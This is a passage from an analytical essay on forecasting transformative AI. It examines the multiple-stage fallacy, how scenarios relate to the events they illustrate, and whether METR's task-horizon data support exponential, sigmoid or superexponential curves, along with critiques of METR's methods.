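*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applied this method to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. It estimated the chance of each step by 2043, assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

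| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A massive expansion of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
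| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.4%. The last five rows are surprises of the kind Ord describes, and there is a 38% chance that none of them derails progress. The five technical and industrial steps have a joint probability of only about 1%, so they account for most of the low estimate.

Critics call this way of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, takes its main example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. The initial 2% might have been reasonable,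 but Trump's chances at the later stages should have been much higher if he had already passed the earlier ones.

The reply is that steps tend to succeed or fail together because they share causes, so the probability of each later step must be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. There may be other routes to the outcome that skip some of the steps. People also dislike giving probabilities near 100%, so adding steps lowers the product of the probabilities whatever the subject.

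Multiplying the chances of individual steps can seriously underestimate the chance that all of them succeed when they depend on a common factor. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the field is on the right track. If it is, each of ten steps has a 99% chance of success, and if not, each has a 54% chance. Each step viewed on its own then has a 90% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 35%. But the chance that all ten succeed is 72%, because each success is evidence that the field is on the right track and so raises the chance of the next, from 90% for the first step to 99% for the last.

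But if each of the ten 90% figures is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, 35% is the right answer no matter how closely the steps are linked. Other routes can still raise the overall chance of success. With two independent routes at 35% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%, and with three it is 72%. Extra routes help much less if they all need the same missing discovery. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the opposite mistake is also possible. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so someone who lists enough weak routes can make almost anything look likely.

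Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of these objections. They admit that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds", but say that their probabilities are conditional. For example, in a world on course for transformative AI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and they also expect higher risks of war and regulation. The pauses of 2026 are consistent with those higher risks, but they lasted only days or weeks, and a derailment that delayed transformative AI past 2043 would have to last years. They also argue that their steps are generic enough to cover most other routes to transformative AI.

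Their result is hard to overturn by changing a single number. Raising the running-cost step from 16% to 60% brings the overall probability to only 1.5%. But that step relies on a comparison with the human brain, and if AI needs far less computation than a brain, it would also need fewer new chip factories. Setting both the running-cost and chip-factory steps to 90% gives about 4%. To reach 10%, the ten steps would have to average 79% (a geometric mean) instead of the original 58%, which is a big change but not an absurd one.

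A better reason for doubting the 0.4% is that the list of steps may be wrong. The forecaster Nuño Sempere separates the probability a model gives from the probability someone should hold after asking whether the model is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ten steps describe the problem poorly, and that the forecaster would then fall back on 20%, which is within the 10% to 45% range held by the judges of the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered. The combined estimate is 2.4%, six times the original, and most of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A forecast below 1% for an event within 20 years requires confidence that the list of steps is correct, and multiplying more steps doesn't provide that confidence.

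In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere also argues against dismissing every low product as biased. A low answer may mean that the method is at fault, or that the outcome really does need many things to happen, and he suggests giving some probability to each. He is writing about catastrophe from AI, but the advice applies equally to forecasts of dates.

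A list of necessary steps also tends to push the forecast date later, while the model of random surprises spreads the possible dates in both directions. This is because each step on the list can only prevent the outcome by the deadline or have no effect on it. The list includes surprises that speed things up, such as reasoning models, only if the forecaster thinks to raise the later probabilities or add another route.

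### A scenario and the event it illustrates

The same arithmetic applies to detailed stories about the future. The Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* compares two possible events from Joe Biden's presidency: that Kamala Harris becomes the next president, and that Biden is removed from office and Harris becomes president. The longer description can't be more likely, because it is only one of the ways the shorter one could come true. It may well sound more likely, since it includes an explanation.

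*AI 2027* is a scenario of this kind. Suppose a scenario has a 35% chance of coming true in every detail, and the event it leads to has a 90% chance of happening by some route. If a detail then turns out to be wrong, the chance of the event drops only to about 85%. Critics would therefore be mistaken to treat each wrong detail as a refutation. Readers would also be mistaken to raise their estimate of the event because they find the story convincing, unless it shows them a route they had overlooked.

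A failed detail in a scenario should count more if the predicted event depends on it. The scenario can name the wrong leading company without much effect on the forecast. But if it predicts an early date because it expects AI to speed up AI research, and this doesn't happen, the early date is no longer justified.

### When the distant outcome is easier to call

The premise looks false in some cases. To predict the temperature of a cup of tea ten minutes from now, someone would need to know about the cup, the lid and the draught from the window, but to predict it for tomorrow they would need to know only the temperature of the room.

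When a quantity tends to return to a usual level, the error in forecasting it levels off over time. Suppose the quantity closes half of the gap to that level each year and also receives a random shock. In units of one year's typical shock, the typical forecast error is 1.0 after one year, 1.12 after two and 1.15 after ten, because old shocks fade about as fast as new ones arrive. In a random walk with the same shocks, the error after ten years would be 3.2 and still growing.

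Some quantities connected with AI have a known limit, just as hot tea cools only to room temperature. A score on a fixed test can't exceed 100%, so the eventual score may be easier to predict than next year's. Nobody knows of a similar limit for AI ability in general, or whether there is one within reach.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a more important exception. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they separate "easy calls and hard calls" and put the date of smarter-than-human AI among the hard ones. They think someone can know a technology is coming without knowing when, as Leo Szilard did when he warned of nuclear weapons in 1939.

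A call that seems easy in hindsight can look hard at the time. *Failures in technology forecasting?* quotes Ord's account of how Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atom, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and how Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. Ord adds that Rutherford's remark was partly self-defeating, because it annoyed Szilard into looking for a way. A commenter on the piece notes that Enrico Fermi, four years before he oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, put the chance that one was possible at about 10%. The commenter concludes that most of the information needed to settle the question was not yet available to Fermi.

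Szilard's call in 1933 was a good guess about an unsettled question. By the time of his warning in 1939, experiments had shown that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. The call had become easier because physicists had learned more about what was possible, which no amount of data on the pace of earlier research could have shown them. People also remember Szilard because he was right, so a fair test would have to include everyone who was equally sure about a technology that never came. There is also disagreement about whether enough is known about what is possible to make smarter-than-human AI an easy call.

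Still, the example shows a limit to the premise. Suppose a technology is possible and has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it arrives within ten years is then 65%, and within fifty years it is over 99%. Wars, bubbles and new methods would change the yearly chance, and so the date, but would have little effect on whether the technology eventually arrives. Sempere reasons similarly about AI. He accepts that ever more capable systems would at some point become dangerous, but doubts that this can justify predictions about specific near-term dangers.

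Some surprises could change the eventual outcome too. If each year also brings a 2% chance of something that rules the technology out for good, such as a permanent ban or the collapse of the societies able to build it, the chance that it ever arrives is 83%. Most of the surprises Ord lists would delay or redirect AI, and few would stop it permanently. Compounding therefore weakens claims that AI will transform society in 2031 or that today's leading company will build it, but it does much less to weaken the claim that AI will transform society eventually. Someone who doubts that last claim has to argue that the technology is impossible or that something will block every route to it.

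## Which curve the AI data support

According to the argument's third premise, no short-term trend in AI is reliable enough to extrapolate. The best candidate is METR's task horizon, which has stayed close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale since 2019. But people have also fitted the same data with curves that level off within months or reach infinity before 2030, and some fit about as well as the straight line.

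### One series, several doubling times

Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days for 2019 to 2025. METR's January 2026 revision gave 196 days for a fit starting in 2019, 131 for one starting in 2023 and 89 for one starting in 2024. Progress may have accelerated, or the shorter doubling times may result from which models and tasks were included.

The choice of tasks affects the measured trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the old tasks with the new, larger set. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend.

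Three models are enough to see the size of the effect. The table gives the average doubling time between GPT-2 (February 2019), GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Both rows use GPT-2's two-second figure from the old tasks, because METR did not test it again.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (49 months) | GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 (32 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 6.7 months | 5.6 months |
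| New tasks | 7.3 months | 5.0 months |

Growth sped up on both sets, by about a fifth on the old tasks and by nearly half on the new ones. On the old tasks, METR's confidence interval is 162 to 223 days for the whole period and 129 to 211 days for models since 2023, so a constant rate could explain both. On the new tasks, the interval for models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which ends just below the long-run interval.

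Better evidence of a real acceleration comes from outside METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four measures of progress, then checked how well each curve predicted the following months. The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's task horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three sped up, and two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

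WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The acceleration is therefore probably real, but it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

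Although an acceleration is established, the current rate remains uncertain. Epoch AI could not give a precise figure because several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. A trend whose slope has changed by a factor of two or three within its short record is also a weaker basis for a long-term forecast than one with a constant slope, because it could change again.

The faster pace may be temporary. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts this, but points out that the gain would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times as long as after two years of doubling every seven months, a difference equal to two more years of progress at the old pace.

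Later data make it less likely that the slowdown had already begun when one commenter on the post said it had. The commenter's reason was that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3. That horizon was about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 3.1 hours for the leading model of April 2026. It doubled 3.6 times in about 14 months, or about once every four months, although METR changed both its tasks and its calculation in between.

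### A sigmoid through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support slowing growth at least as well as an exponential. They took METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted a sigmoid:

*h* = γ · σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here *h* is the task horizon and *d* is the model's release date. The parameter γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the curve's steepness and the date of its inflection point. Kwa and colleagues had also considered a sigmoid, but placed its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint appeared.

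They also proposed a model with two parts:

*h* = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base term represents what a model gains from its size, its data and ordinary training. The reasoning term represents what reasoning models gain from their extra training, and it is zero for all other models. Each term follows its own sigmoid, with an estimated inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability began to level off just as reasoning took over, so the two together looked like one continuous exponential.

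Ge and colleagues then compared how far each curve lay from METR's estimates. They do not give units for the errors, but the sizes suggest that they measured time in minutes. The last column shows the square root of each error, which is the typical distance in minutes between the curve and the estimates.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
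| Single sigmoid | Horizons in raw time | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | Successes and failures on tasks | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two-part model, flexible curves (splines) | Successes and failures on tasks | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The single sigmoid is the only curve in the table that was fitted to minimize squared error in raw time, the measure on which it seems to win easily. That measure depends almost entirely on the longest horizons. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of two, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the miss is only 0.3 minutes, and its square is 0.09. A curve that overshoots GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes by 10% has a squared error of about 300, more than 3,000 times as much. If the error is measured in logarithms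 instead, the tenfold miss has almost 600 times the squared error of the 10% miss.

A fit in raw time will run close to the last few points, and the rest will have little effect on it. Eight of the 15 models came out after August 2024, and they mostly determine the shape of the three-parameter sigmoid. METR's uncertainty also grows in proportion to the horizon, which is a reason to prefer logarithms. Its interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes. A curve that passes within about five minutes of estimates this uncertain is probably fitting noise.

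The sigmoid also fits the early models poorly. Its doubling time is constant at first and then only lengthens, but the doubling time in METR's series shortened after 2023. By a rough calculation, a sigmoid that passes through METR's 2025 estimates and has its inflection point in June 2025 gives GPT-4 a horizon of about five to fifteen seconds, whereas METR measured five minutes. It gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second. These errors barely affect a score calculated in raw time.

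The last row of the table shows that these scores are weak evidence about the shape of growth. The two-part model with exponentials turns into METR's exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so its best-fitting version can't have a larger error than METR's. Yet its error in the table is eight times as large. The difference must come from how Ge and colleagues fitted the model, since they matched task results rather than minimising this error.

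They acknowledge that comparing curves with different fitting aims isn't fair. They also measured every error on the points used for fitting, because there were too few models to set any aside for testing, and their own curves have more parameters than METR's. A curve with more parameters will usually lie closer to the points it was fitted to, whether or not it predicts new points well.

The two-part model is the more serious proposal because it can account for the change that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived. Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about technologies that multiply one another's effects. If several of them follow sigmoids with inflection points at different times, their product keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last inflection point, though more slowly as each technology levels off. Extending METR's trend therefore means predicting that new breakthroughs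 will keep arriving. They may, since breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another one as large as reasoning is coming.

They say they want to show how fragile forecasts of continued exponential growth are, though they call such growth plausible. They do not claim to have shown that progress is levelling off. The later version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats the modest aim. Their analysis supports that aim much better than it supports the title's claim.

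### The models that came next

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which the single sigmoid put in June 2025. METR's time-horizon estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, which implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes.

One model had arguably passed it already. METR's January table, published 11 days before the date on the preprint, listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the old tasks. Ge and colleagues did not include it. The estimate's interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not have settled the matter.

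Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives its horizon as 11 hours and 59 minutes, after a correction that lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Counting only tasks that METR has never published reduces the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, still twice the sigmoid's ceiling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that tracks these results, gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

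These results refute the single sigmoid. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* says that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic effectively debunked the paper on the day it appeared. Scott Alexander puts the paper's curve first in his list of sigmoids that people drew too early. But a wrong date for levelling off doesn't show that growth will never level off. The two-part model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and it gave much the same forecast as METR's long-run exponential until about July.

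The new models were well above that exponential as well as the curve that levelled off. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 pace implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview came close to that by the spring. Cotra had made her own software engineering forecasts only a month before writing, and they already seemed much too conservative to her. Ge and colleagues were right that forecasts from these data are fragile, though this time progress was faster than expected.

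### A curve that reaches infinity

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* departs from a steady exponential in the opposite direction. It forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods extends METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes in early 2025 until it reaches a level the forecaster considers sufficient. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, set that level at ten years of work, and a co-author set it at a month and a half.

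The two forecasters each gave a probability of roughly 40% to a constant doubling time. They gave about the same to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third 3.65. The time for all the doublings together is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the first doubling time, and the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. In general, if each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the last and the first takes *T*₀, the curve reaches infinity at *T*₀/α. The horizon after time *t* is

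*H* = *H*₀ · (1 − α*t*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

where *H*₀ is the starting horizon. The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when α is 10%), so *H* grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero. The next table compares this curve with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, counting 2,000 hours to a work-year.

| Time from start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
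| 6 months | 38 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 12 months | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 months | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 months | 64 hours | 5 work-years |
| 45 months | 256 hours | infinite |

The curves are almost the same for the first year but very different after three years. A forecaster who assigns 40% to the right-hand column is therefore making a strong claim about the long run that the first year of data can hardly test.

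The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived this equation from the model's code and showed that, oddly, the date at which the curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on where it starts. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings, which would take over 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. Because each doubling in the model is shorter than the last, they all fit into the same 45 months. When a Reddit user ran the model from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

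The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that this revealed a flaw, but not one that affects forecasts from the present. The shortening is meant to begin once AI can do useful work for more than a few minutes, so nobody should start the model earlier. He also thinks a model of runaway progress may reasonably give nonsense after the runaway. This is a fair defence of the curve over a limited range, but it means that METR's older data, with horizons of seconds or a few minutes, can't support the curve.

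### The case for shorter doublings

Mowshowitz separates two reasons for expecting growth to speed up. The first is that AI will help with AI research. *AI 2027*'s model applies this effect to all of its curves, so even the supposedly exponential one grows faster than an exponential. The second is that each doubling might become easier as tasks get longer. He argues that someone who can work reliably for a year has solved most of the difficulty of working for ten.

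*AI 2027* guesses that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. This agrees with its 10% figure, because each stretch is roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is 0.53. Titotal doubts the guess because an amateur can often do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long project takes experience. An AI also has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from.

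Lifland's reply, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, is mainly about much longer tasks. He thinks going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, but he is less sure about going from weeks to months. If he is right, the shortening could begin beyond the range anyone has measured. A later version of his model allows for such a delay, which makes the idea more plausible but also harder to test against the data.

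The effect of AI on research is easier to check against the past. Titotal ran that part of the model backwards and found it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Mowshowitz accepts the calculation but replies that AI agents might be of little use until they pass some threshold and then improve quickly, so a large speedup could follow a small one. He adds that the model doesn't work this way and would need changing.

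*AI 2027*'s preferred method began by using a sigmoid to forecast when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The team took that score to be the level of the best human. They assumed a ceiling of 2.0 for the sigmoid and found that values from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference to the date. Titotal objected that with a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. When Titotal fitted a sigmoid to the same RE-Bench scores without fixing its ceiling, the curve showed AI already close to its maximum.

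Titotal did not believe the pessimistic fit either, because data from before the inflection point are little help in predicting where a sigmoid will level off. The same problem applies to Ge and colleagues' curve for reasoning, since they placed its inflection point four months after publication. *AI 2027*'s simulation didn't use the fitted curve, because the forecasters had supplied their own dates. Lifland said the curve had informed them and agreed to make this clear.

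### Six stories for the same points

Titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. The curves were almost impossible to tell apart over the period with data, but one reached infinity before 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

He then drew six curves, each with a story to justify it, and calculated when each would reach the two levels that the *AI 2027* forecasters had chosen. He does not endorse any of the curves.

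| Story | 80% horizon of 1.5 months | 80% horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–2025 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
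| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Some of the stories fit the data only if inconvenient points are ignored, for example by claiming that the earliest models were too weak to count. Still, an intelligent person could have believed any of them in mid-2025. The two fastest now look wrong. The predicted month and a half is about 250 working hours, more than six doublings above the 3.1 hours reached by April 2026. That result also counts against the long-run exponential, which would have given about one hour, but not against the last story, which has a ceiling of ten hours.

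Mowshowitz grants that many curves fit METR's points and thinks *AI 2027*, if anything, understated the uncertainty. Progress might be slower or faster than the model suggests. But he objects to judging the forecast by the standards of physics, because people have to make decisions about AI with or without a precise model, and a rough forecast with stated reasons is more useful to them than none. Lifland similarly defends the model as the "least bad" one available and says forecasters should use judgement to adjust their calculations where data are lacking.

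He also reported that even for someone confident that doublings don't get easier, the model gave a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He had already revised the model to include uncertainty about the 10% figure, and the median in his preferred version moved to 2030.

These replies are reasonable defences of a broad forecast, but not of the superexponential curve as a regularity in the data. Lifland accepts that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. Spreading probability over several curves is sensible when the data don't show which one is right, and it produces the wide range of dates that the general argument supports. The model's early dates depend on its developers' judgement about AI research, which readers have to assess separately from METR's trend.

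### Two years ahead and ten

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, compared the curves more formally and got the same result as titotal's drawings. It reanalysed METR's task results with a statistical model that estimates task difficulty and AI models' ability together. It tried four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four predicted success and failure on the tasks almost equally well, each with an average squared error of 0.067, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 50%.

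The four curves gave very different forecasts. Three eventually reached a horizon of 125 years, while the fourth almost never reached one month. Adding METR's older models didn't distinguish the curves either, although it produced a visible bend that no single smooth curve fit well.

METR's exponential accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.98). People often cite this fit to defend the exponential, but the horizon grew from seconds to hours over the period, so many steadily rising curves would account for most of that variation. The high R² shows that growth was large compared with the noise, which nobody disputes.

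Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends on the unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index has grown roughly linearly since 2024, while the task horizon has grown exponentially. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes, and he doubts that either shows the true shape of AI progress. A forecaster who extrapolates either trend also assumes that its unit will keep its meaning at levels nobody has yet measured.

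The fits are still informative about the next two years. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, METR's three doubling times give horizons of about five weeks of work, four and a half months, or a little over two work-years at the end of that period. The longest is 22 times the shortest, but all three exceed one month. Someone who is sure that AI won't manage month-long test tasks within two years must therefore expect growth to slow soon and sharply, and should be able to explain why. The fits can't rule out such a slowdown, and they leave the size of the increase very uncertain.

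After ten years, forecasts based on the same three doubling times differ by a factor of more than five million. The curves that level off or reach infinity would widen the gap further, and they fit the existing points about as well. Epoch AI's comparison tested the curves on unseen data, but mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. No comparable test exists for ten years. A confident ten-year forecast therefore needs other support, such as a reason to expect further breakthroughs or a known obstacle to them.

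More data will help distinguish the two curves only if METR can measure longer horizons. About 14 months after *AI 2027*'s starting point, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months predicts an 80% horizon of 2.2 hours, and the superexponential curve predicts 2.9 hours. The measured horizon of 3.1 hours is closer to the second, but METR found that reasonable changes to its calculation can raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100%, so this measurement doesn't establish which curve is right. For early 2027, the curves predict 10 hours and 38 hours. That gap should be wide enough to detect, but METR's current test set has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

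## Whether the measured trend tracks the event being forecast

Even if forecasters could safely extend a trend line, they could use it to date an event only if they knew what value on the line corresponds to that event. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection on the website of If Anyone Builds It, using the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Even if perplexity follows a straight line, nobody can tell from it in advance how well a model will play chess.

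METR's task horizon seems to address this objection by measuring tasks in hours of human work, but people can still disagree about how long a horizon the event requires. *AI 2027*'s forecasters chose two different levels for a superhuman coder, a month and a half of work and ten years of work, which are 6.3 doublings apart. Even if they agreed on the whole curve, their dates would differ by 2.3 years at one doubling every 131 days, or by 3.4 years at one every 196 days.

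### What a doubling of human time is worth

Human time is a good unit for AI ability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and by a regular amount. METR's calculation assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks, using results from 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from how often the models succeeded at it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

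The curve is close to a straight line at most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are on average barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore gained much less ability than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both have moved the same distance up METR's chart.

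Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by hiding a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them. The curve's average score was better than that of a METR-style straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the finding changes estimates of past progress more than estimates of current ability.

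They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Their own direct estimates of AI ability match METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996), and match their corrected horizons less closely. METR's trend line may therefore track growing ability well but be less reliable when read in hours.

The label matters most to long-range forecasts, because none of these 228 tasks is longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty must stay the same for longer tasks. If it does, and AI ability keeps growing at the rate that now doubles the horizon every 131 days, going from 16 hours to a 2,000-hour work-year would take about 2.5 years. At the same rate of growth, it would take 1.3 years if each further doubling of length added half as much difficulty as it does now, and five years if it added twice as much.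 The superexponential curve in *AI 2027* partly assumes the faster case.

Outside software, the time a task takes a human may be a poor predictor of whether AI succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's trial with video-understanding tasks, where human time and AI success had a low correlation. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A forecast about office work in general therefore can't simply rely on METR's trend line.

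### How far METR's choices move the result

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry estimates how much the horizons depend on decisions that could reasonably have been made differently. The last column of this table converts each effect into time, assuming the horizons double every 131 days.

| Change | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Shift in date |
|---|---|---|
| A different mix of tasks | often up to half or double | 4 months either way |
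| A different curve for success rates | up to 35% lower | up to 3 months later |
| Only unpublished tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3 months later |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | about 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | 2 months later, possibly 0 to 6 |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | up to 1 month later |

The shortage of long tasks causes much of this uncertainty. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 set that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. Barry's analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks probably take less time than their labels indicate, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

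The fitted curve can also give odd results near the edge of the test set. Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

Removing the published tasks and correcting for noise would together reduce the same model's horizon from about 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, a delay of about five months. That would more than halve the estimate of what the model can do, but would change a forecast five or ten years ahead only slightly. Errors that grow with the horizon would affect the forecast more, because they would change the slope of the trend. The noise correction gives some sign of such errors, since it lowers the 50% horizons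 of the newest models and barely affects those of older ones.

### Test tasks and ordinary work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real software work for the trend to be much evidence about jobs. A program scores every answer, which rules out tasks that need a judgement of quality. The AI never has to work with or against other agents, it can usually waste resources without penalty, and a single mistake rarely makes it fail. The environment also doesn't change unless the AI changes it.

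METR's staff listed these differences themselves and rated tasks for 16 kinds of messiness. No model in the original paper had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But those models date from early 2025 or before. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so messiness seems to have lowered success rates without slowing their improvement, at least in METR's tests.

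Witkin also criticizes how METR measured human completion times. The largest group of tasks in the original set had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. METR recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, so slow work earned more, though there were bonuses for speed. If these engineers took twice as long as typical ones, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. Correcting this would shift the forecast date by one doubling time but leave the slope of the trend unchanged. A bias that grew with task length would also change the slope, and three attempts per task are too few to rule that out.

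He also worries that models had memorised solutions, because about a third of the tasks in the collection that group comes from have public solutions. Barry checked the newer set and found that leaving out its published tasks usually changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%, which is fairly reassuring. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, largely because it did far better than its predecessor on a handful of published research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

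The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success rate. He wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. In it, he says that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI, and that a measure that requires success only half the time leaves this problem out.

METR's formula gives a rough idea of how much the success rate matters. The horizon for a success rate *p* is

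*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

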